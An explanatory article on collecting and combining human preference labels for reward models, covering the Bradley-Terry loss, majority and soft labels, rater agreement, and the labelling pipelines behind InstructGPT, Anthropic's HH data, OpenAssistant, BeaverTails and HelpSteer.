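# Human preference labels for reward models: one rater's judgement or several combined

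## How a human comparison becomes a training label

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and developers train it to predict which responses people prefer. They need one because a program cannot check much of what people want from an AI system, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. The judgements come from raters, who may be paid workers, volunteers or users. In each comparison, a rater judges two responses to the same prompt, and the training label records which one was judged better. A developer can base the label on one rater's judgement or combine several raters' judgements of the same comparison. The two practices differ in cost and can train the reward model to give different scores.

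### Where the reward model stands in training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into a usable assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from the older model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then judged the model's own responses to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy (the language model under training) to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure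 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model is usually a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. Developers can also use that number outside reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many responses per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the policy to imitate them. Best-of-N sampling requires no further training. The system generates N responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

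Human comparisons are a smaller part of post-training than they were in 2022. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, by 2026, training on long tasks with many steps, and AI systems now supply much of the preference feedback. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same preference labels without a separate reward model. In its loss, a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

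### What a rater sees and returns

A rater typically sees a prompt or a whole conversation with two responses below it. The interface determines which judgements the rater can give, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows how much interfaces vary. Anthropic's early research tool had raters read a conversation before judging it. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side, and the public evaluation site Arena adds a button for a tie.

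In the simplest case, the rater picks the better of two responses. In one of Lambert's examples, response A is the single word "Paris" and response B adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower; the rater picks B. A graded preference also records how much better the winner is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". A scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point one that Anthropic used for early Claude models, has no midpoint, so the rater must favour one response. Raters can also score each response separately, say 4 out of 5, and a developer can then make a comparison by pairing the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

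Rankings yield the most comparisons per task. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed each rater between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked them to rank the responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. All 36 come from one person and are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. The overlap, meaning the number of raters who independently judge the same comparison, is one regardless of the ranking's length.

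Before training, developers usually reduce a rater's answer to a binary signal, even if the rater used a graded scale, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. He adds that the preferred response may still be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn from a vote, the training procedure needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

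P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P is a probability, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses to the prompt, and exp is the exponential function. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the reward margin. A's chance of winning is 50% at a margin of 0, about 88% at a margin of 2, and about 12% at a margin of −2. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the margin and the probability unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to another score.

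*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of how a rater chooses, from which the formula can be derived. The rater's impression of each response equals the response's score plus random noise, and the rater picks the response with the higher impression. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the probability of choosing A is exactly the logistic function of the margin. The model assumes that the amount of noise is the same for every response, which matters once raters disagree.

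Training then looks for scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison this means lowering the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where "chosen" is the response that the label names as better, "rejected" is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is the predicted probability of the chosen response minus 1. That slope gets closer and closer to zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so a little more margin always lowers the loss a little further.

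Some developers have tried to use the graded answers in training. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a term from the difference between the two responses' scores inside the loss. The term was larger for strong preferences than for weak ones, so clear wins needed a bigger gap in score. Lambert reports that Meta removed the term for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished at scale.

### One comparison under five labelling schemes

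Suppose three raters judge the Paris comparison. Two prefer the one-word answer, A, and the third prefers the fuller answer, B.

A developer who collects a single label asks only one of these people. The label is A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, depending on who gets the task, and the dataset doesn't show that the others might have answered differently.

The majority label is A, so the loss is the same as if all three raters had chosen A. It keeps falling as the margin grows.

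In all-labels training, each vote is a separate example, so two examples have A as the chosen response and one has B. The two A examples push the margin up, and the B example pushes it down. They balance when the predicted probability of A is 2/3, which corresponds to a margin of ln 2, about 0.69, because the odds of A are then two to one.

A soft label replaces the individual votes with the fraction of raters who preferred A. If two of three raters preferred A, the loss is 2/3 times the loss for label A plus 1/3 times the loss for label B. This is one third of the loss from using all three labels separately, so both losses reach their minimum at the same point.

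| Reward margin | Predicted probability of A | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label | Loss in all-labels training (sum of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.35 | 4.05 |

If every comparison has three raters, the only difference between all-labels training and soft labels is that the all-labels loss is three times as large. This doesn't change which scores minimize the loss. If the number of raters varies, all-labels training gives a comparison with five raters five times the weight of a comparison with one, while soft labels give both the same weight.

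Under consensus filtering, the developer keeps only the comparisons on which the raters agree. The reward model then trains on pairs that raters found easy to tell apart, and learns about harder comparisons only indirectly.

Majority voting, soft labels and consensus filtering give different results only when raters disagree. If three raters all choose A, the majority label and the soft label are identical, and consensus filtering keeps the comparison.

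Training on a single rater's label gives, on average, the same loss as training on a soft label. If two-thirds of raters prefer A and one is chosen at random, the expected loss is 2/3 times the loss for A plus 1/3 times the loss for B, which is the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of answer options and show that sampling one vote adds only random variation, most of it on examples where people disagree. Each comparison is still labelled either A or B, so the averaging happens across a dataset, where the reward model is trained on many similar comparisons whose labels sometimes differ.

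Their experiment used image classification, so it is only indirect evidence about preferences. With the full set of human votes for each image, drawing a new vote on every pass through the data gave an error of 0.505, measured against the distribution of votes. Soft labels gave 0.510 and majority labels gave 0.728. In another test, reusing the same drawn vote for 50 passes gave an error of 0.669, compared with 0.503 for drawing a new vote each time. A dataset with only one label per comparison has no other votes to draw, so training for more than one pass must reuse the same label. But developers commonly train reward models for only one pass to avoid overfitting, which should limit the harm.

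Whether 2/3 is the right target for the Paris comparison depends on why the third rater chose B. If the rater misread the task, the developer wants to remove that vote's influence, and a majority label does so here. If the rater likes fuller answers, the vote reflects a real preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws the same contrast between the standard Bradley-Terry approach, which treats raters as interchangeable sources of information about one underlying reward, and soft-label training, which can aim to reproduce the observed shares of votes. A match between predicted probabilities and observed shares is called calibration.

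Soft labels are also limited, because a reward model with one score per response can represent disagreement only as a smaller margin between the scores. Fang and colleagues found smaller margins with soft labels than with majority labels. The scores don't show whether a margin of 0.69 means that everyone finds the two answers nearly equal, or that two thirds of people firmly want brevity and one third firmly want detail.

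### How to measure agreement

The agreement rate is how often two raters make the same choice on the same comparison. If three raters vote A, A and B, one of the three pairs agrees, so the rate for that comparison is 1/3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, their reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on about as often, 72.4% of the time.

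Agreement rates look better than they are, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons and make the same choice on 70. Each picks the left response 60 times and the right response 40 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick left 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both pick right 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of comparisons by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

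The correction for chance depends heavily on how often each rater picks each side. If both had picked left 80 times out of 100, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.06. If they had picked each side equally often, kappa would be 0.40. A kappa from one dataset therefore can't be compared with a raw agreement rate from another without knowing how often the raters picked each side. Neither figure distinguishes careless raters from careful ones with different preferences.

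### What a fixed budget buys

A developer who can afford only a fixed number of judgements must choose between labelling more comparisons and labelling some of them more than once. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes two training sets of 50,000 labels, one with ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts and the other with one label for each of 50,000 prompts. An AI model produced the labels, and the two sets were used with different training methods, so comparing them does not show which split is better for human raters.

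A developer who can collect 50,000 judgements might get one on each of 50,000 prompts or ten on each of 5,000. Single labels cover ten times as many prompts, but the developer cannot tell a near tie from a clear win on any one of them and has no direct measure of agreement. Ten votes per prompt allow the developer to form a majority or soft label, or filter for consensus, but leave the other 45,000 prompts unlabelled. Developers have built pipelines of both kinds, and which is better in statistical theory depends on the assumptions made about the raters. Developers can also collect one judgement on most comparisons and pay for second and third opinions only on some.

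## Pipelines that collect one judgement per comparison

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published four detailed papers on how they collected human preference data. The models are obsolete and developers have since changed parts of the method, but the papers are still useful. In two of them, the teams explain why they asked only one rater about most comparisons, and in all four they describe how they tried to keep out bad labels without getting a second judgement on every comparison.

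### How many raters judged each comparison

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They usually collected one label per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". Where they had enough repeated labels to check, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. The team accepted this lower agreement so that raters could label more comparisons.

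Ouyang and colleagues gave a similar reason two years later. Because of the cost, they had only one contractor label most of the InstructGPT comparisons, which they list as one of the study's limitations. They write that repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. If a text affects a minority group more than other people, a developer might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

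In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sent 5% of their queries to five raters each to measure agreement, but they do not state how many raters answered the others. Their label counts include these repeated judgements. If each remaining query went to one rater, a dataset of 60,000 labels would cover 50,000 different queries, and 12,500 of the labels would come from the 2,500 queries that five people answered.

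Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had raters chat with a model and pick one of two replies at each turn. They do not say how many raters judged each comparison. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the same protocol with "a crowdworker" labelling each pair. The singular is consistent with one label per pair, but neither description rules out repeated labels.

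| Project | Raters | What a rater returned | Size | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers working through the labelling company Scale AI | The best of four texts | 5,000 labels for the main style models, up to 60,000 for summarization | Five for 5% of queries; no figure for the rest |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Freelancers from Upwork and workers from the labelling services Scale and Lionbridge | A position on a nine-point scale between two summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Usually one |
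| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | A ranking of four to nine responses | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | Mostly one |
| Bai and colleagues | Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | The better of two replies, with a strength of preference | About 162,000 comparisons | No figure in the account of data collection |

Even the pipelines that relied on single labels had several raters judge some of the same items. In the Reddit project, each rater got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compute agreement rates and show raters where they had disagreed. When Ziegler and colleagues compared a pair of finished models, three raters judged each of 1,024 test items, and the majority decided which model won the item. A mistaken judgement matters more among 1,024 test items than among tens of thousands of training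 labels, where random errors partly cancel out.

### What the raters compared

Ziegler and colleagues worked with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on two kinds of task. In one, raters read an excerpt from a book and picked the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. In the other they picked the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. Offering four options spreads the cost of reading the original over more candidates. The reward model's loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to four:

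P(b is best) = exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

If the chosen text leads each of the other three by 2, the formula gives it a 71% chance of winning, compared with 88% against a single rival. The rater's choice shows that this text beat the other three, but not how those three rank.

Before settling on this format, the team asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a choice, but it made raters harder to check. Good raters used the scale differently, so the team had to normalize the scores. When most answers fell on 7 or 8, a rater could get past the quality filter with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training, because raters adjusted their standards to the policy's current output.

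Before the comparison, Stiennon and colleagues had the rater read each summary without the original post and write down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might have missed. The rater then read the post and marked, on the nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The loss used only which summary the rater preferred.

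In Anthropic's protocol, raters had much more influence over what they compared. They wrote the prompts themselves, in open-ended conversations about any text-based task, and the reply they chose became the next turn of the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, all made by the same rater and each including the text of the earlier turns. For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply each time. The researchers chose this design so that raters could trick the model as thoroughly as possible, but they came to believe that it made training an assistant that was both helpful and harmless more difficult. They recommend that others ask raters for the better reply in both tasks. The dataset contains roughly 162,000 comparisons, about 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

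Anthropic's raters also indicated how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference and gave all the others equal weight. With one rater per comparison, that rater's doubt is the only direct sign that two responses were hard to tell apart, so discarding weak preferences works like discarding comparisons on which several raters disagree. It is unclear whether this helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but that leaving them out was worse than keeping them.

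### From one ranking to many pairs

InstructGPT's rankings yielded more pairs per response read than the four-way choice did. Across 33,207 training prompts, they must have yielded between about 200,000 pairs (if every ranking had four responses) and 1.2 million (if every ranking had nine). The number of separate human judgements is far smaller than the number of pairs.

Suppose a rater ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. This gives six labels: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. If the rater missed a factual error that should have put A last, three of the six labels are wrong because of one oversight. If six different people had each judged one pair, some might have missed the error, but each person's oversight would have affected only one label.

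The pairwise labels taken from a ranking also can't contradict each other. Separate votes on the six pairs among four responses can come out in 64 ways, and in some of them A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Without ties, there are only 24 possible rankings. Once the rater has put A above B and B above C, the label on A and C adds no information.

The pairs also repeat the same texts, which is why Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting when they shuffled the pairs. Each response in a ranking of K appears in K − 1 pairs, so a response from a nine-way ranking could contribute to eight updates of the reward model in a single pass through the data.

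With all the pairs from one prompt kept together, the loss for that prompt is

L = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where Σ means that the terms for all the pairs in the ranking are added up. The reward model scores each response once, and those K scores are enough to calculate the loss for every pair. This saves computation, and the team reports much better accuracy and loss on validation data.

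The fraction in front of the sum turns it into an average, so each prompt has the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it yields 36 pairs instead of six. Averaging doesn't make the judgements independent, and a rater's misunderstanding of the prompt can still affect the whole ranking.

### Choosing and training raters

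A developer with only one label per comparison can't tell whether a surprising choice was a mistake or a matter of taste. OpenAI's teams dealt with part of this problem before the main labelling began by choosing raters whose judgement was close to their own.

Applicants for the InstructGPT project took a screening test. The researchers had flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or violent passages, in a set of prompts and responses, and they checked whether applicants flagged the same passages. They also compared applicants' rankings of responses with their own and had applicants write answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers kept the team small because that made it easier to stay in close contact with contractors who worked on the task full-time. Contractors could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

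Stiennon and colleagues used paid training to help select raters. New raters worked through a shared set of summaries, and on some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. Raters were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

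Tests like these select for agreement with the developer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned their model with their raters' preferences and also with their own, through their instructions and their answers in the chat room. The screening also didn't clearly make raters more consistent with one another. A second group from the same suppliers, who hadn't taken the test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters (77% against 73%). The test was mainly meant to find people who noticed sensitive content, so this isn't a sign that it failed.

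### Hidden test questions

Scale AI used a different check for Ziegler and colleagues. It first trained a few trusted raters with the researchers' instructions and about 100 comparisons the researchers had labelled. Several trusted raters then answered a large set of questions, and Scale used the ones they agreed on as benchmarks. It mixed these in with its freelancers' real questions and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. It could test freelancers more often on the types of question where it was less certain of their work, and it removed those who did badly.

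This method requires several judgements on each test item, even if each training query gets only one. The test items are questions on which experienced raters agreed, so a freelancer can do well on them and still be erratic on close calls. In this project, the test texts also came from the original language model. Training made the policy's output look different from them, so an attentive freelancer could in principle have worked out which questions were tests.

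Quality control was harder because the team collected labels on summaries while the policy was still learning and retrained the reward model 19 times during that process. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels could already have gone into training. The researchers concluded that they should collect data in large batches in future to leave more time for checks. They also note that their label counts understate the human work involved, because they leave out the test questions and the discarded work of removed raters. In a short project, these can cost more than the training labels.

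The checks also missed a habit that many raters seem to have shared. The final summarization models copied whole sentences from their sources 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. This was partly reasonable, since copied sentences are usually accurate and the researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. But the researchers also suspected that some raters had been checking mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

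More votes from the same pool would probably not have fixed this, because the 96% and 84% already came from majority votes among three raters. A majority vote can correct one rater's slip, but not a shortcut that most raters use. The researchers thought a less ambiguous task might help more than extra labels. For example, a rater could describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction. Two raters might disagree about which problem matters most and still agree that both problems are real.

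### Direct contact, spot checks and removal

Stiennon and colleagues built their process in response to that experience. They sent raters large batches of comparisons between rounds of training, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements in video calls. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves to see how closely each rater agreed with them. Most batches included comparisons between an early model's output and the summary written by the post's author. A change in how often raters favoured one side would have suggested that their criteria were shifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

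The team fired its weakest raters during the project. However, removing the labels of raters with poorer agreement rates didn't improve the reward model's accuracy. This suggests that a mediocre rater's labels can still be worth keeping once a developer has paid for them. It doesn't mean that a developer could skip selection altogether, because these raters had already passed the initial training.

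Anthropic checked its raters much more lightly. Bai and colleagues began with US workers who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data at that stage, and the researchers assessed those workers by reading their conversations. They looked for sophisticated and varied writing because they thought people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies better. They kept a list of preferred workers, banned a few whose work was very poor, and recruited others through Upwork in a similar way.

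They did not filter workers for agreement with anyone else. When they checked afterwards, researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with OpenAI's projects. They had hoped that a large and varied dataset would be about as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked one, and they appeal to the "wisdom of the crowd". But the crowd was small, since 20 people produced 80% of the data. If those 20 contributed equally, each would account for 4% of the data, enough for one person's tastes to have some influence on the reward model.

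Reading a rater's conversations also shows little about how carefully they check facts. The raters had instructions to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful, but they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. A second rater who didn't click on the links would also have missed the problem.

### Testing the labels through the reward model

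A developer can also use reward models trained on single labels to check whether groups of raters judge by similar criteria. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. This test works even if no two groups judged the same comparison. A large drop in accuracy could have revealed a group that used very different criteria from the others, but the test would not have detected bad criteria that all five groups shared.

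To test whether Anthropic's reward models gave realistic probabilities, Bai and colleagues sorted held-out comparisons by the difference in reward between the two replies and counted how often the rater had chosen the higher-scoring one. The models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

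One would expect this if individual raters' votes average out over many similar comparisons. But neither the training data nor the test data included the comparisons with the weakest preferences, so the result provides little evidence about close calls. Calibration could also be good on average even if groups of raters had opposite tastes.

In a smaller check on about 320 comparisons, the choices of Anthropic's largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters' did. Training on many people's choices may have averaged out some of their individual errors. The researchers suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy on it was several percentage points lower than on the full test set.

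### When the rater is the user

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the responses. The contractors had to guess what the customer wanted without seeing how the customer would use the answer, and they skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear. A ChatGPT user who chooses between two answers to their own question knows what they meant, and may notice that one answer solves their problem while the other only looks polished.

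User votes normally come from one person per comparison, because a second reader would have to guess what the user wanted. Anthropic's paid raters wrote their own prompts, so a useful second opinion was hard to get on their judgements as well, but Anthropic could read their work and choose whom to keep.

A developer has much less control over ordinary users. It can't give them paid training before they vote, and test questions would interrupt what they came to do. Many users have little reason to read both answers closely, and a careless click produces the same label as a considered choice. The developer has to rely on the number of votes or try to infer how attentive a user is from their other votes. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of random clicks, but it doesn't correct for a preference most users share for answers that merely look good.

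### Human and AI labels

*Constitutional AI* reduced the role of human raters in Anthropic's process by replacing their harmlessness labels with AI feedback. The researchers still used human comparisons to train a helpful model, and they trained baseline models on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the earlier work, raters had to provoke harmful replies to collect the harmlessness data, and the researchers had warned them that they might come across upsetting material.

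Lambert reports that developers have since come to get much of their preference feedback from AI systems. Repeated judgements are also easier to get from an AI system than from people, but ten answers from one model show only how consistent that model is, not how ten people would have voted.

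## Pipelines that collect several judgements and combine them

NVIDIA had one rater score each response in its preference dataset HelpSteer, published in 2023. For the next version, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) required at least three raters per response, because early tests had convinced them that agreement between raters was crucial for training.

Two projects had already collected overlapping judgements by then. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,500 volunteers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked one another's replies. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), paid raters judged the safety and helpfulness of a language model's answers to provocative questions. NVIDIA later added two datasets of direct comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues,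 2024) contains comparisons of the response pairs in HelpSteer2, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 new comparisons covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English.

### Voting, averaging, merging rankings and discussion

People use the word "aggregation" for several different operations, which can turn the same judgements into different labels.

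Voting counts the raters on each side but doesn't account for how strongly they feel, and an even number of raters can tie. MultiPref, a preference dataset from 2024, has judgements from two crowdworkers and two screened experts for each comparison, so a vote can split two against two. If both experts are on the same side in a tie, a developer might reasonably follow them instead of choosing at random.

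Averaging treats the judgements as numbers. On NVIDIA's scale for comparisons, −3, −2 and −1 mean that Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 mean that Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better. If three raters answer −3, 1 and 1, Response 2 wins a vote by two to one, but the average is −0.33, which favours Response 1.

An average is reliable only to the extent that raters use the scale in the same way. A rater who often answers "much better" moves the average more than a more cautious rater does. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from Scale AI's raters cluster around "better" on both sides, while labels from the raters for the multilingual comparisons, supplied by the translation company Translated, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to give firmer answers, or that the multilingual prompts may have been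 easier and the responses closer in quality.

Merging rankings means building one order from several raters' orders of the same responses. With two responses, this is a vote. With three or more, the votes on each pair can form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the merged order then has to contradict one of those results.

Discussion changes the judgements themselves. A rater who noticed a false claim can point it out to two others who missed it, which counting votes cannot do. But a confident rater can also talk the others out of a sound judgement, and people who have discussed a comparison no longer give independent opinions about it. Among these datasets, BeaverTails comes closest to using discussion among raters. Its vendor gathered raters' questions and discussed them with the research team almost daily for part of the project. When a rater disputed the safety label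 of a response, the researchers re-examined the comparison and corrected it themselves rather than asking the raters to reach agreement.

### How OpenAssistant merged rankings

OpenAssistant's volunteers saw a conversation with two or more replies to its last message and dragged the replies into order. Kilcher and colleagues list settings that required three rankings for each set of replies. The team changed its settings during the project, so some sets may have needed a different number.

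To merge the rankings, the team used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. In the paper's example, two raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C. The program first counts the votes on each pair. A beats C three to zero, B beats C three to zero, and A beats B two to one. It then draws an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, starting with the strongest results, and skips any arrow that would complete a circle, though none does in this example. Finally, it puts the reply that no arrow points to first, removes it, and repeats the step with the remaining replies. The merged order is A, B, C.

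The program has to skip an arrow when the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose seven raters rank three replies, three in the order A, B, C, two in the order B, C, A and two in the order C, A, B. A beats B five to two, B beats C five to two, and C beats A four to three. The program draws the arrows for the two larger majorities first and skips the third because it would complete the cycle. The merged order is therefore A, B, C, even though most raters preferred C to A.

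Ranked pairs doesn't work well with only three rankings. If three raters' rankings of three replies form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each result is two to one, so the final order depends on which result the program reaches last. This can't happen under the listed settings, because a message could have at most two replies and ranked pairs then reduces to a majority vote. It could happen under other settings if a message collected more replies.

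The released label is each reply's rank in the merged order. The team then split the order back into pairs to train a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A pair on which all three raters agreed then has the same kind of label as a pair on which they split two to one.

Before anyone ranked a reply, other volunteers checked it for spam, broken guidelines and poor quality. The listed settings are three reviews per reply and an acceptance threshold of 0.6. The rankings therefore mostly compare replies that passed this review, and a reward model trained on them learns from fewer very bad replies than the volunteers wrote.

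### Repeated safety labels in BeaverTails

BeaverTails labels safety and helpfulness separately. A rater first checks a question and answer pair for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm. The pair counts as safe only if it passes all 14 checks. In a second task, a rater ranks several answers to one question, already marked safe or unsafe, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. Every safe answer must come above every unsafe one in the harmlessness ranking.

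If someone wrongly marks a harmless answer as unsafe in the first task, a rater who follows the rule has to rank it below every safe answer. Raters could therefore flag a safety label they thought was wrong and rank the answers by their own view of safety. The research team then checked the comparisons that involved the flagged answer.

The smaller of the two releases has 30,207 question-answer pairs, each with a safety label from one rater. The larger one has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different pairs, or about 3.35 per pair. The counts suggest that the larger release lists each rater's safety label separately and leaves developers to combine them. They could use all the labels, take a majority vote, or treat an answer as unsafe if even one rater did. The last rule catches harm that most raters overlooked, but it also lets one overcautious rater get a safe answer labelled unsafe.

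The second task produced 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. The instructions treat exact ties as very rare. Raters who found one were to write a note or mark the ranking as very uncertain on a confidence scale from 0 to 3.

Ji and colleagues found that the design of the task mattered at least as much as who did the rating. In the first two weeks, raters judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step. The researchers rejected every batch the vendor, AIJet Data, submitted in that period, and much of the ranking data was unusable. The raters and the researchers had different ideas about what made an answer to a harmful question harmless, and collecting repeat labels would not have fixed that. When the team split the task in two and broke safety into 14 separate questions, agreement in its quality checks rose by about 15%.

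Afterwards, AIJet's reviewers checked every judgement. The researchers then examined at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the judgements they examined. They didn't aim for complete agreement, partly because that could have pushed their own biases into the data.

### When HelpSteer2 called in more raters

For HelpSteer2, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three raters scored each response at first. If their highest and lowest helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it.

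Each response had 3.41 raters on average. If extra raters were always added in pairs, and at most once per response, about one response in five needed them. Giving every response five raters would have taken almost 50% more judgements, and much of that extra work would have gone to responses on which the first three raters already agreed.

The team then kept the three sets of scores that agreed most with each other. Reviewers at Scale AI, which supplied the raters, checked each judgement at least twice and removed work from raters whom they distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped a pair of responses if the helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the data. They chose that limit as a compromise, recognizing that some disagreement comes from personal preference rather than misunderstanding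 the task.

Scores like these don't always match direct comparisons. A developer can treat the response with the higher helpfulness score as the winner, but many pairs have equal scores. Wang and colleagues checked the scores against direct comparisons of the same pairs and found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. In 7.4% of all the comparisons, the combined preference was a tie even though the helpfulness scores differed by at least a point.

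### From raw scores to a label

In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five raters compared each pair on the scale from −3 to 3. The researchers left out 0 so that raters would look for small differences instead of choosing a neutral score. A rater could answer "neither response is valid" if both were too poor to compare, and the researchers ignored those answers when they combined the scores.

Suppose four raters compare two explanations of how to back up a phone and give scores of −1, 2, 2 and 3. The pipeline keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 3, and drops the −1. The remaining scores span 1 point, which is within the limit of 2. Their mean is 2.33, which rounds to 2, so the final label is "Response 2 is better". A standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of that label, but other losses can use its strength, for example by counting this comparison twice as heavily as one with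 a label of 1.

Changing the invented scores shows how the rule treats disagreement. Most raters prefer Response 2 in every row below.

| Raters' scores | Share preferring Response 2 | Three closest scores | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 2, 2, 3 | 75% | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | Label 2, used in training |
| −1, 1, 1 | 67% | −1, 1, 1 | 2 | Label 0, not used in training |
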